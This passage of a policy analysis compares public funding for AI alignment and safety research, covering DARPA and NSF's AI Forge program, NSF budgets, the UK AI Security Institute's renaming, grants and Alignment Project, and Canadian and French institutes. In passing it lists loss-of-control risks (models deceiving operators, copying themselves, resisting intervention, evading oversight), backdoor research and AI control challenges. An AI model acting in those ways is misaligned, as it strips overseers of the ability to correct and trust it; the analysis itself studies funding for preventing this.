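By a rough count, nine of the 15 challenges concern understanding or correcting a model's own behavior and five concern attackers. The remaining one falls in between and is about tracking where each part of an AI system came from, including the parts that other AI systems wrote. Alignment makes up a much larger share of these challenges than of CAISI's 2027 budget request, which didn't mention it.

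The military purpose still affects the research questions. DARPA wants sandboxes and automatic corrections that don't reduce "mission effectiveness" or "mission performance". In the challenge on models that keep learning after deployment, it takes the position that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks". Researchers who think such a model would be too hard to oversee in combat could apply for money to make it safer, but DARPA has already decided in the guide that it should be built.

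DARPA plans to revise the list every six months. The second version has nine challenges in four areas, according to *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, a page by GovSignals, the company that runs the program's website. Two of the nine are under adversarial robustness, so the share of challenges about attackers fell from a third to less than a quarter. A new challenge covers control of AI systems that do research and run experiments on their own. The fourth area, AI assurance, mostly combines two earlier challenges, which are to verify scientific results that exceed human expertise and to produce evidence that a system is fit for a particular mission.

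### Who chooses the research

Companies and security agencies gave input first. DARPA and NSF list workshop guests from AI companies and government but none from universities, although universities will do the research. DARPA also drew on conversations with the people who wrote the Action Plan.

Under the program's rules, a university picks one of the published challenges and submits a short proposal. A Governing Council, led by DARPA with NSF as co-lead, invites some teams to a "Pitch Day" and chooses the winners. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, handles applications and negotiates contracts. According to Marge, the program also has two advisory boards, one made up of leading AI companies and the other concerned with national security.

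This arrangement gives a civilian science agency more say in choosing projects than it has in most defense research. But GovSignals' *About AI Forge* lists 13 government sponsors, and only NSF and CAISI are civilian. The others include the Army, Navy and Air Force, Cyber Command, Special Operations Command and IARPA.

The companies' position is more awkward. On its program page, DARPA invites them to "help shape the verification infrastructure" for the next generation of AI and to gain "national security credibility". Khlaaf and West warned that AI companies were setting the standards for their own products. In this program, the companies helped write the list of problems, and some of the research is meant to produce the tests that officials will use to approve AI systems for military use. But excluding the companies would have meant losing expertise and access to models that universities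 lack.

Nearly 130 universities responded to DARPA's call for interest, and the agency described the response as proof of "urgent, nationwide demand". MIT, Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and the University of California, Berkeley were among them, but Stanford and Princeton were not on the forum's list in August. Each response was at most eight pages long and did not commit the university to anything, so the number is mainly evidence that universities wanted to learn about the funding.

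### How much money, and has anyone received it?

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), the notice that asked for those responses, describes projects of "$750K to $3M or higher" lasting up to a year, with several awards each year. The first round capped each project at $1.5 million, including overhead but not cloud computing.

DARPA's notice and guide give no total for the program. As an illustration, ten awards a year at the first-round cap would cost:

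10 × $1.5 million = $15 million

That would be 50% more than CAISI's maximum appropriation for 2026. With only five awards a year, AI Forge would be smaller than CAISI.

A firmer figure is hard to find in DARPA's budget, partly because the agency reorganized its accounts in fiscal 2026. Forecast International's *DARPA’s Advanced Technology Development and Commercialization* (2026) describes a new $974 million project with the same name as the larger program that contains it. DARPA requested $1.73 billion for that larger program, part of it for classified work, according to HigherGov's *DARPA Advanced Technology Development*. It also merged older basic research accounts into a new one, for which it requested $360.5 million, according to HigherGov's *Emerging Opportunities*. A $15 million program would be easy to miss in any of these, and the budget can no longer be compared line by line with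 earlier years.

The forum's site listed 129 universities in late August but no active projects or published results. By then the first round had closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. In late November the home page had the second list of challenges but still didn't mention any awards. It also still listed a schedule for October 23 as forthcoming, a month after that date, so the page may have been out of date. DARPA could have chosen winners without announcing them there.

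The program moved quickly for government research but slowly compared with AI development. Sixteen months after the Action Plan, it had a research agenda and a long list of interested universities, but no publicly listed grants.

### Misalignment or battlefield reliability?

Defense and intelligence agencies were paying for research on trustworthy AI well before the Action Plan. Most of this research has dealt with enemies or with reliability in the field, and only some bears on whether a model has the goals its developers intended.

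| Program | Began | What it studies | Misalignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GARD (DARPA)** | 2019 | Defending machine learning against inputs designed to fool it | No |
| **TrojAI (IARPA)** | 2019 | Finding backdoors that somebody has hidden in a model | Indirectly |
| **AIQ (DARPA)** | 2024 | Mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can do | Indirectly |
| **SABER (DARPA)** | 2025 | Attacking military AI systems to find their weaknesses | No |
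| **CLARA (DARPA)** | 2026 | Combining machine learning with logical reasoning that people can verify | Indirectly |
| **AI Forge (DARPA, NSF)** | 2026 | Interpretability, control and robustness | Yes |

TrojAI is the most relevant of the earlier programs. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input, and a model that had learned to hide its goals might do the same. But because people plant backdoors, researchers can build test models with known backdoors and measure how often a detector finds them. This is much harder to do for a goal that arose by accident.

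DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* calls for a team that attacks AI-equipped ground vehicles and helicopters by physical, electronic and cyber means, then works out how much their weaknesses would matter in use. The research has almost nothing to do with alignment, but it does test particular systems for particular jobs, which Khlaaf and West found missing from the Pentagon's approach to large models.

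CLARA could eventually help with alignment, because a system that reasons in explicit logical steps is easier to check. The military wants it in order to speed its own adoption of AI. Machine learning alone is hard to verify, which has slowed its use in critical military applications, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*. DARPA expects participants to release open-source software, so civilian researchers could use the results.

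AI Forge therefore changes what defense money buys. Some earlier programs produced tools that alignment researchers could borrow, but AI Forge includes the model's own goals among the problems it funds researchers to solve.

### A small part of military AI

The sums are tiny next to the rest of the Pentagon's AI plans. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration requested $1.45 trillion for the Pentagon in 2027, 44% more than Congress provided for 2026. An unsigned analysis, *FY 2027 Department of War Budget*, puts the AI portion at $58.5 billion, including $46 billion for infrastructure. The Pentagon's entire AI request for 2024 was $1.8 billion, but the new total probably covers much more than the 2024 figure.

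Defence Blog, a military news site, found a far lower figure for infrastructure, $4.2 billion, in the defense-wide procurement request. The program had received nothing in 2025 or 2026. The $46 billion figure may include other accounts, but even $4.2 billion is more than the administration requested for the whole of NSF.

If AI Forge cost $15 million a year, it would equal about 0.026% of the larger AI total. That total includes data centers, which exaggerate the gap because they cost more to build and equip than research does to staff. But even without infrastructure, AI Forge would equal only about 0.1% of the remaining $12.5 billion.

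Critics of race rhetoric expect this pattern, in which total AI spending rises and alignment's share shrinks. But the rise is only a request, and much of it depends on a separate budget law. All the infrastructure money that Defence Blog found is "mandatory" funding, which would come from that law instead of the annual spending bills. The administration wants $350 billion of the Pentagon's total to be mandatory, according to the Pentagon's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026).

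### What happened to civilian grants

The clearest civilian program was NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million competition that opened in 2023. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, helped pay for it. NSF wanted systems that stay safe in conditions outside their training, and it encouraged work on inspecting models' internal logic for behavior that ordinary tests would not reveal. The inspection work is close to AI Forge's first interpretability challenge. NSF awarded $10.9 million in the first round and took a second set of applications in January 2024.

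AI Forge is the closest thing to a successor, with NSF as the junior partner. Researchers can also apply to NSF's general computer science competitions, which have no separate budget line for alignment. NSF's overall budget is therefore the best available guide, though a rough one, to the funding civilian researchers could hope for.

| | 2025 | 2026 requested | 2026 enacted | 2027 requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
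| **NSF** | $9.06 billion | $3.9 billion | $8.75 billion | $3.96 billion |
| **DARPA** | $4.15 billion | $4.57 billion | $4.32 billion | $5.04 billion |

The enacted NSF figures and the 2027 request come from the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing. The first two DARPA figures come from NCSES's *Federal budget authority for National defense (050) R&D and R&D plant*, a government statistical table, and the last two come from DARPA itself. The two sets of DARPA figures may not measure exactly the same thing, so small differences between them mean little.

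For 2026, Congress rejected nearly all of the proposed NSF cut and gave the agency more than twice what the White House had requested. DARPA got about 5% less than its request and slightly less than the $4.39 billion it received in 2024. These totals do not show a shift of research money from NSF to DARPA in the Trump administration's first full budget.

The 2027 request would break sharply with the past by cutting NSF's budget 55% and raising DARPA's 17%. NSF expects it would then fund 7% of competitive proposals, down from 18%. A former NSF director told Congress in 2021 that even then the agency could afford only half of the proposals that deserved support.

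AI funding at NSF would also fall. The agency lists AI as a priority, along with quantum science, biotechnology and advanced materials, but the $655.2 million requested for it is less than NSF planned to spend in 2025. The administration says it wants American dominance in all these fields. That stated goal came with an increase at DARPA and a cut at NSF, although both agencies pay universities to do AI research. The choice of agency seems to have mattered more than the subject or how officials described it.

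The stopgap that covers NIST also covers NSF, so for now the cut remains a proposal.

NSF has also become less independent. In April 2026 President Trump dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, which sets NSF's policy and approves its major awards. An executive order from August 2025 requires senior political appointees to review grants across the government. Researchers who prefer civilian money because it keeps them at a distance from the administration would get less distance than in 2023.

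NSF began canceling existing grants in April 2025, mainly those on diversity and misinformation. Some of the canceled projects would count as AI safety under a broad definition that includes bias and deceptive content. The cancellations are weak evidence about alignment research in the narrower sense. They are even weaker evidence that defense money replaced civilian grants, because NSF canceled the projects for their subject matter and had no defense program to pay for.

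### Who can apply, and can they publish?

Many of the same people can seek both kinds of money. AI Forge is for American universities and military academies, which are also NSF's main applicants. But AI Forge is harder to enter in several ways:

- Each university may submit one proposal per round. A campus with four alignment groups has to choose among them.
- Project leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents, while NSF generally has no such rule.
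- A lead researcher must spend at least 20% of their time on the project.
- Employees of the national laboratories can't take part, even as partners.

Other foreign researchers may join a team, including as technical leads, but they need approval before the team can pitch. Permanent residents must also submit a form explaining their participation and two identity documents. These rules affect many people because many graduate students in the field come from abroad. Civilian grants also have security rules, including mandatory training and a ban on taking part in certain foreign recruitment programs, but those rules don't exclude researchers for lacking a green card.

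DARPA classes AI Forge as fundamental research, a federal category for research that scientists ordinarily publish, and wants the teams to release their software under a permissive open-source license. An alignment method developed with this money could therefore spread to other laboratories and foreign institutes, unlike CAISI's unpublished tests of American models.

A few signs suggest this could change. In its June notice, DARPA asked universities whether they could handle classified research or controlled information, and whether publication restrictions tend to delay their contracts. Those questions may be routine for a defense agency, and the first round's rules required all proposed work to qualify as fundamental research. No project has yet published anything that would test the promise.

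### Testing for displacement

The timing of NSF's safety competition doesn't fit the idea that defense programs displaced civilian ones. Its second round closed a year and a half before the Action Plan and more than two years before AI Forge invited universities to respond. AI Forge may have filled a gap that already existed.

Congress also funds the two agencies through different bills, NSF through the commerce, justice and science bill and DARPA through the defense bill, so a dollar added to DARPA doesn't automatically come out of NSF. The two budgets could still affect each other when leaders decide how much each bill may spend.

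The White House proposes to change that connection in its 2027 budget. *Fiscal Year 2027 Topline* (2026) would cut nondefense spending by $73 billion, enough to cover only about a sixth of the $441 billion increase for the Pentagon. To separate the two, it would move much of the defense money through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. The stated reason is that Democrats could then no longer hold that money back "in exchange for wasteful nondefense spending increases".

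That bargaining used to help civilian science, because a party that wanted more for defense had to offer something for civilian programs in return. If it ended, military AI budgets could grow without matching growth at NSF. Defense money is more likely to displace civilian grants this way than through a direct transfer, and the effect would reach alignment research only as a small part of civilian science.

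AI Forge could replace civilian grants most directly through NSF's own contribution to the program. In Marge's diagram of AI Forge, the council that DARPA and NSF lead appears to provide the program's "base funding", but NSF's share isn't public. If that share comes out of money NSF would otherwise have spent on open AI competitions, the defense program replaces some civilian grants dollar for dollar. If DARPA pays for nearly everything, AI Forge is mostly an addition, at least while Congress keeps NSF's budget near its current level.

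Whether AI Forge could make up for a large NSF cut depends on how much NSF spends on alignment now. Under the 2027 request, NSF's research and education funding would fall by roughly 58%. Suppose alignment grants fell by the same proportion and AI Forge spent $15 million a year of DARPA's money. The break-even point would be:

$15 million ÷ 0.58 ≈ $26 million

The total would rise if NSF now spends less than $26 million a year on alignment and fall if it spends more. The safety competition paid out $10.9 million in its first round, which suggests NSF spends less than $26 million, but alignment projects funded through general competitions could bring its spending above that.

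The same amount of money would not fund the same research either. An AI Forge project lasts a year and must address a question from the government's list. NSF grants commonly last about three years, long enough to support a doctoral student through most of a thesis, and researchers can propose their own questions. A professor who lost an NSF grant and won an AI Forge project of the same size would have to hire differently, and might have to drop any student whose visa status delayed the approval.

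## Did UK funding grow after safety became security?

UK AISI changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in February 2025. Its planned funding fell at first, from £66 million to £60 million a year in the next spending settlement, but in October 2026 the Treasury promised an additional £120 million. Alignment research received new money sooner, through a grant fund the institute opened in July 2025, though companies and foundations supplied some of it.

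### The budget after the renaming

In 2023 the British government gave £100 million to a taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, told MPs that Britain was "investing more than any other nation in AI safety", according to a UK Parliament transcript. The £100 million was start-up money rather than an annual budget, so it can't be compared directly with later figures or adjusted for inflation.

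DSIT's annual figures for the institute start with an allocation of £66 million for 2025–26, which the department published in April 2025, seven weeks after the renaming. But the money came from a settlement the Treasury made in the autumn 2024 Budget, according to CaSE's *DSIT allocations confirm strong overall settlement, but tight UKRI finances* (2025), an analysis by a group that campaigns for science funding. The new name could therefore have affected the institute's share of the department's budget but not the size of that budget.

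The June 2025 Spending Review was the first settlement under the institute's new name. It gave the institute £240 million of the £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The government had published that plan a month before the renaming, mainly to promote economic growth.

The table shows the annual amounts that DSIT published in October 2025. The inflation adjustment assumes 2% a year, the Bank of England's target. The Treasury announced the extra £120 million without a timetable, so the last two rows assume it is split equally over the three financial years from April 2027.

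| | 2025–26 | 2026–27 | 2027–28 | 2028–29 | 2029–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **October 2025 plan** | £66m | £60m | £60m | £60m | £60m |
| **The same, in 2025–26 prices** | £66m | £58.8m | £57.7m | £56.5m | £55.4m |
| **With the extra £120m** | £66m | £60m | £100m | £100m | £100m |
| **The same, in 2025–26 prices** | £66m | £58.8m | £96.1m | £94.2m | £92.4m |

Under the October 2025 plan, the institute's budget would have lost 16% of its value in four years. Over the same period, DSIT expected its total research budget to grow faster than inflation. Only two of the nine budget lines it published, the institute's and the one for Britain's contribution to EU programs, were lower in 2029–30 than in 2025–26.

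DSIT said in a footnote that the £60 million a year would "maintain current operations". The £6 million drop may therefore reflect one-off grants in 2025–26 rather than a plan to shrink the staff. Even so, ministers had promised more under the institute's old name. In January 2025 a Treasury minister wrote in HM Treasury's *FST letter on AI governance* that the government was committed to "supporting and growing" the institute and giving it a basis in law.

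### The October 2026 Budget

John Healey, the chancellor, announced the extra £120 million just before the Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists it under the heading "AI Security" and says it will fund testing, research and technical standards. Alignment research could qualify, but the Treasury didn't set aside an amount for it.

Keeping the budget at its 2025–26 value would have cost about £277 million over four years, £37 million more than the settlement. Nearly a third of the new money makes up for that shortfall, and the rest is real growth. At £100 million a year, the institute would receive about 13 times the largest amount Congress has given CAISI.

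The Treasury's announcement and Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, list the security measures in the package:

- **£165 million** for biosecurity, including a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats.
- **£120 million** for UK AISI.
- **£70 million** for a center that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure.
- **£60 million** for using AI in cyber defense.
- **£40 million** for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls.
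- **£24 million** for cybersecurity in hospitals, schools and other public services.

UK AISI gets a quarter of the £479 million total. Most of the rest is for defence against people who might use AI to attack Britain. The exception is the agentic security unit, which deals with systems that escape their controls, something they can do without anyone telling them to. But the unit's job is to catch and respond to such systems, not to research how to build systems that stay under control.

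Ministers have committed much more money to British AI companies and chips than to the institute. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the government was investing £1.6 billion in "sovereign AI capabilities", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That is more than six times the institute's four-year settlement. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended such spending by saying that Britain couldn't rely entirely on technology built overseas. This argument is a milder version of the race frame, and it too has brought more money to AI itself than to AI safety.

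### What the new name added and dropped

Peter Kyle announced the renaming at the Munich Security Conference, a few days after an AI summit in Paris. Protecting national security and preventing crime would become "founding principles" of Britain's approach to responsible AI, according to *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), a notice from the defense and aerospace trade body ADS. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the name "better reflects" the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. He presented the change as a more accurate label for existing work, although it came with a new team on criminal misuse and a promise not to focus on bias or free speech.

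The institute's founding plan largely supports that account. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states, "Both AI safety and security are in scope". It also argues that only governments could test for some national security risks, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. Security was thus one of the original reasons for creating the institute.

The plan had four areas of testing, and the institute has since treated them differently.

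| Area planned in 2023 | After the renaming |
|---|---|
| **Misuse:** help with cyberattacks, weapons or disinformation | Continued, with a new team on crime |
| **Harm to society:** bias, manipulation, threats to privacy and democracy | Narrower, with no focus on bias |
| **Safeguards:** whether attackers can break a model's protections | Continued, including through grants on resistance to misuse |
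| **Loss of control:** deceiving operators, copying itself, resisting intervention | Expanded, with sabotage tests and the Alignment Project |

Kyle told Parliament that the institute had never centered on bias or free speech, which was fair, since bias was one item in one of the four areas. But the founding plan also proposed tools for finding bias in training data, so dropping the subject did remove some proposed work. The institute still does some research on harm to society, including its 2026 paper on sycophancy.

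DSIT still used the word "safety" in its annual report for 2025–26, which described the institute's work as "AI safety and security research". By then the institute had tested more than 30 models and published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Britain could easily have justified more secrecy in the name of security, but the institute has continued to publish its tests. These include tests of American models, while CAISI's recent public assessments have covered Chinese ones.

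This comparison sets a plan against later results, so it can't show how many people changed subjects. An institute could keep all its old topics and still move most of its staff to cyber testing. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the minister, Narayan (2026), said the institute had more than a hundred technical experts in October 2026 but didn't divide them by subject.

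The renaming was also less unusual than it looked. Well before 2025, the chair of a Lords committee complained about the "continual name changes" of the taskforce that became the institute, according to another UK Parliament transcript.

### How the Alignment Project works

The strongest evidence that alignment research gained after the renaming is the Alignment Project, which UK AISI launched on July 30, 2025, with more than £15 million. Researchers could apply for three kinds of support:

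- Grants of up to £1 million, open to several disciplines, including computer science and cognitive science.
- A share of up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon, for experiments that most universities can't afford.
- Investment from private funders, for companies trying to sell alignment methods.

Kyle also used security language in the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, saying that alignment had been "at the heart" of the institute's work since its first day and tying that work to "safeguarding our national security". The announcement also gave an economic reason, that solving alignment would remove lack of trust, one of the biggest obstacles to people adopting AI. It applied this argument to hospitals and businesses, whereas CNAS makes a similar one about armies.

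By February 2026 the fund had grown to more than £27 million and awarded grants to about 60 projects in eight countries. The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the AI Security Institute. The average was roughly £450,000, more than twice the maximum under the institute's other grant programs.

### Who paid for it

OpenAI's £5.6 million was nearly half of the £12 million increase between July and February. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives the amount as $7.5 million and says the company wants to support approaches that researchers can pursue outside the leading AI labs. Microsoft, Australia's AI safety institute and several private funders also joined after the launch.

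The table sorts the backers named by the AI Security Institute and shows how few of them have a published contribution.

| Source | Backers | Amount in the British announcements |
|---|---|---|
| **British government** | UK AISI, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | Not given |
| **Other governments** | Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes | Not given |
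| **Companies** | OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic | £5.6 million from OpenAI |
| **Computing credits** | Amazon | Up to £5 million |
| **Foundations, investors and research bodies** | Schmidt Sciences, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, Halcyon Futures and others | Not given |

These figures do put a limit on the public share. Subtracting OpenAI's money leaves:

£27 million − £5.6 million = £21.4 million

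If the total also includes all of Amazon's credits, the remainder falls to £16.4 million. British taxpayers must have paid less than that, since the remainder also includes money from the foreign governments, the foundations and the other companies. Even at the upper limit of £21.4 million, the fund would be a fairly small commitment next to UK AISI's own budget, equal to 17% of the £126 million planned for 2025–26 and 2026–27 together.

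The limit excludes the salaries of the institute's own alignment researchers and any alignment work it does outside the fund, so public spending on alignment could be well above the fund's public share.

The fund made Britain an important public backer of alignment research, but it is not yet a regular program because the promised second round has not happened. The institute could choose to pay for that round from the £120 million.

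### The grants on either side of the renaming

The institute was already giving research grants when it was called the AI Safety Institute. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Donelan announced £8.5 million for Systemic Safety Grants. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported that a first phase of £4 million would pay for about 20 projects. Each could receive up to £200,000, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

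After the renaming, the institute opened a £5 million Challenge Fund, also with grants of up to £200,000. In SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said the fund would support research on resisting misuse, keeping people in charge of autonomous systems, and preparing society for new threats. Keeping people in charge of these systems is alignment research, but the other two subjects mostly aren't.

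The two programs look similar, and the £4.5 million left after the older program's first phase is close to the Challenge Fund's £5 million, so the later fund could be partly relabeled money. However, Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* calls it "fresh funding", which suggests the money was new, and says it covers areas critical to national security. Either way, the security-framed fund had the same maximum grant as the older program and a smaller total than the £8.5 million announced in Seoul.

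Outside the institute, ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, announced a much larger program in 2024, the £59 million Safeguarded AI. It aims to give mathematically rigorous assurances about how advanced AI systems will behave, which would be stronger evidence than passing a set of tests. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that the new fund was far smaller than Safeguarded AI. ARIA's whole budget, which covers many other subjects, was due to more than double between 2025–26 and 2029–30.

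| Program | Announced | Amount | Alignment research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safeguarded AI** | 2024 | £59 million | Yes |
| **Systemic Safety Grants** | May 2024 | £8.5 million | Unclear |
| **Challenge Fund** | 2025, after the renaming | £5 million | Partly |
| **Alignment Project** | July 2025 | £15 million, later £27 million | Yes |

Whether grants grew after the renaming depends on whether ARIA is counted. With ARIA, Britain announced £67.5 million before the renaming and £32 million after it, including private money. Without it, the institute's own programs total £8.5 million before and £32 million after. The programs run for different lengths of time, so neither comparison gives an annual rate. British public funding for alignment began before the renaming, and the largest program was already under way by then.

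### Did the name make the difference?

Supporters of the security label could argue that it protected the institute from something worse than a £6 million cut. The renaming came as governments were turning from AI safety toward growth, and an office with "safety" in its name might have been an easy target. Nobody can rule this out, because we can't know what the institute's budget would have been under its old name. Still, a label that protects a budget ought to help it at least keep pace with the department's other budgets, and nearly every other line in DSIT's table did better.

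The £120 million is better evidence for the security label, because the Treasury put it under that heading. The difficulty is timing. The institute had used its new name for 20 months by then, and a great deal else had changed:

- Models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing, which put pressure on governments to act, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.
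- Andy Burnham had become prime minister. In July 2026 ministers said the institute would move into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, as Computer Weekly reported.
- Burnham had given the AI minister a seat at the cabinet table and had promised to make AI a priority of Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027.

Any of these could have increased funding under either name. The move also brought the institute closer to political control, much as CAISI's officials were moving closer to the White House. In Britain, though, a budget increase followed.

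Ministers had also changed how they described the threat. In February 2025 Kyle's examples were all crimes and attacks by people. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published 16 days before the Budget, ministers proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to cover "AI loss of control risk", where autonomous systems evade human oversight. They also announced plans for handling major incidents involving AI agents. If security language did help to win the £120 million, by then it included the central worry of alignment researchers.

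The institute's own scientists made much the same point on November 29, when they wrote to Burnham that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they were highly uncertain. Burnham read the passage to a parliamentary committee the next day, according to a transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The scientists also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The letter came a month after the Budget, so it can't explain the increase, but it may affect how the institute spends the extra money.

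The record for the first year and a half best fits the idea that the new name changed little. The budget stayed roughly level, most research areas continued, and small grants kept the same ceiling. Dropping work on bias and adding a crime team were real changes, but there are no public figures for how much money either involved.

Earlier decisions explain more of the growth in alignment research. The 2023 plan had already made loss of control a subject for testing and allowed the institute to support "fundamental AI safety research" that others were neglecting. Burnham, a Labour prime minister, credited the Conservative Rishi Sunak with founding the institute. By July 2025, the institute had the scientists and contacts to run a large international fund, which a new office could hardly have put together in five months.

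But the 2023 remit didn't commit anyone to spending £15 million on alignment in 2025. Ministers who had just adopted security language made that decision and defended it in security terms. The British record is therefore hard to reconcile with the claim that security framing drives out alignment research. It is weaker evidence that the framing increases funding for that research, because much of the later growth came from outside funders who had their own reasons for joining.

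### The same money from one foundation

Geoffrey Irving, who was UK AISI's chief scientist when the Alignment Project began, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges" at the time. He has since founded Resolution, a nonprofit that does alignment research. According to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026), Resolution started in June 2026 and announced a $160 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving the following month.

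Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the grant into a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and the researchers' computing needs. The base includes a small budget for grants to other alignment researchers. Coefficient Giving is the only funder for now, though Resolution wants to find others.

At the October 2026 exchange rate, $160 million is about £119 million, almost exactly what the Treasury added to UK AISI's budget that month. The institute has to fund cyber and biological testing and technical standards as well as research, while Resolution can spend nearly all of its grant on alignment. The base alone is about three times the Alignment Project's £27 million, which includes private contributions.

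Public funding had briefly compared much better with philanthropic funding. Transformer estimated that Coefficient Giving, the field's biggest philanthropic funder, gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The Alignment Project was larger than that at its launch, when it was worth about $20 million. Less than a year later, Coefficient Giving had promised a single organization eight times as much.

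## What did other democracies spend, and how did they justify it?

Among seven other democracies, the governments with the strongest security framing don't spend the most on AI safety. France put its institute under its national defense and security secretariat, apparently without giving it much money of its own. Singapore spends the most per person, through a research center it funded in the name of digital trust. Japan comes closest to supporting the idea that security language raises budgets. Its institute's funding grew 23-fold around the time its prime minister tied AI to national security, but that money came from an economic stimulus package.

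| | Body and founding step | Parent | Budget | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Canada** | Canadian AI Safety Institute; 2024 federal budget | Industry department | C$50m over five years (US$36m); another C$50m promised in 2026 | Trust |
| **EU** | AI Office; Commission decision of January 2024 | European Commission | Reportedly €46.5m to start (US$54m) | Protecting rights and consumers |
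| **France** | INESIA; government announcement of January 2025 | Defense and security secretariat, with the enterprise directorate | Apparently little or none of its own | Security and trust |
| **Japan** | Japan AI Safety Institute; prime minister's instruction of December 2023 | Industry ministry and Digital Agency | ¥8.8bn for fiscal 2025 (US$55m) | Industrial policy, with security added later |
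| **South Korea** | Korea AI Safety Institute; now Article 12 of the AI Basic Act | Science ministry | Unknown share of 9.9tn won for all AI (US$6.7bn) | National competitiveness and trust |
| **Singapore** | Digital Trust Centre; named as the institute in May 2024 | Media and technology regulator | S$50m over five years (US$39m) | Trust |
| **Australia** | Australia's AI Safety Institute; National AI Plan of December 2025 | Industry department | A$29.9m (US$19.8m) | Public safety and confidence |

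The conversions for Canada and the EU use assumed rates of US$0.72 per Canadian dollar and US$1.16 per euro. The others use rates implied by news reports from 2025 and 2026.

### Canada pays for outside research

In November 2024, the Government of Canada gave its new AI safety institute an initial C$50 million over five years (*Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2024). The institute shares its initials with the American CAISI but has a different kind of parent body and purpose. It belongs to the federal industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. The department's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the AI minister, Evan Solomon, justifies the decision by calling safety "critical to building public trust in AI systems." Solomon told the Senate of Canada that "adoption moves at the speed of trust."

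Canada's argument for AI safety is mainly economic. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) reports that 12% of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services and that the country ranked 42nd of 47 for trust in AI systems. Half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. The government concluded that more people would use AI if they trusted it, so it put "strong national AI safety capabilities" under the part of the strategy meant to build trust. It also worries about depending on foreign computing, which is closer to a security argument, but it uses that worry to justify Canadian data centers and companies.

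The strategy came with C$50 million to expand the institute, according to Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures*. If Canada spreads that over five years, as with the first commitment, the institute's annual funding will double to C$20 million until the first commitment ends. Canada has promised this additional money while keeping "safety" in the institute's name.

More than half of the original C$50 million budget seems to be for researchers outside the government. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity that organizes research networks, received C$27 million to run the grant program, according to a passage quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2026). For comparison, about 5% of the increase that NIST requested for the American center in 2027 was for grants.

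The grants cover a wide range of subjects. CIFAR announced ten projects in June 2025, on misinformation, aligning models with human values, and safety in real-world use. Two larger projects followed in November, one on fake content in the justice system and one on AI models that treat speakers of minority dialects unfairly. The National Research Council separately runs 13 projects chosen by the government, including work on deepfakes, robots and the risks of autonomous agents.

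Britain ruled out a focus on bias when it adopted the security label, while Canada still funds research on it. That research is easy to defend on grounds of trust, because a biased system gives people a good reason not to trust AI. The trust argument doesn't exclude alignment either. *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, the institute's web page, lists systems that may "hinder human oversight" among the risks the institute studies.

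But a broad mandate also leaves less of a small budget for each topic. The clearest sum for alignment is the C$1 million that Canada promised to Britain's Alignment Project, or 2% of the Canadian institute's original budget, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. A news list on CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024) includes a C$1 million commitment to a "global AI safety initiative" in February 2026. This could well be the same money, because the Alignment Project announced its first grants that month and CIFAR is one of its backers.

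Canada's spending on safety is also small next to its spending on AI capacity. The original C$50 million was part of a package that included C$2 billion for computing, according to another Government of Canada *Question Period Note*.

### France's institute has a security parent

INESIA is the French abbreviation for the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security. The name alone is weak evidence of the institute's framing, because French uses *sécurité* for both safety and security. The Canadian institute's French name includes the same word.

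INESIA's parent body is better evidence. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which coordinates security policy for the prime minister, leads INESIA with the government's enterprise directorate, according to InDiplomacy. Four existing organizations do the work: the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, a government center for digital regulation called PEReN, and the national measurement laboratory, LNE.

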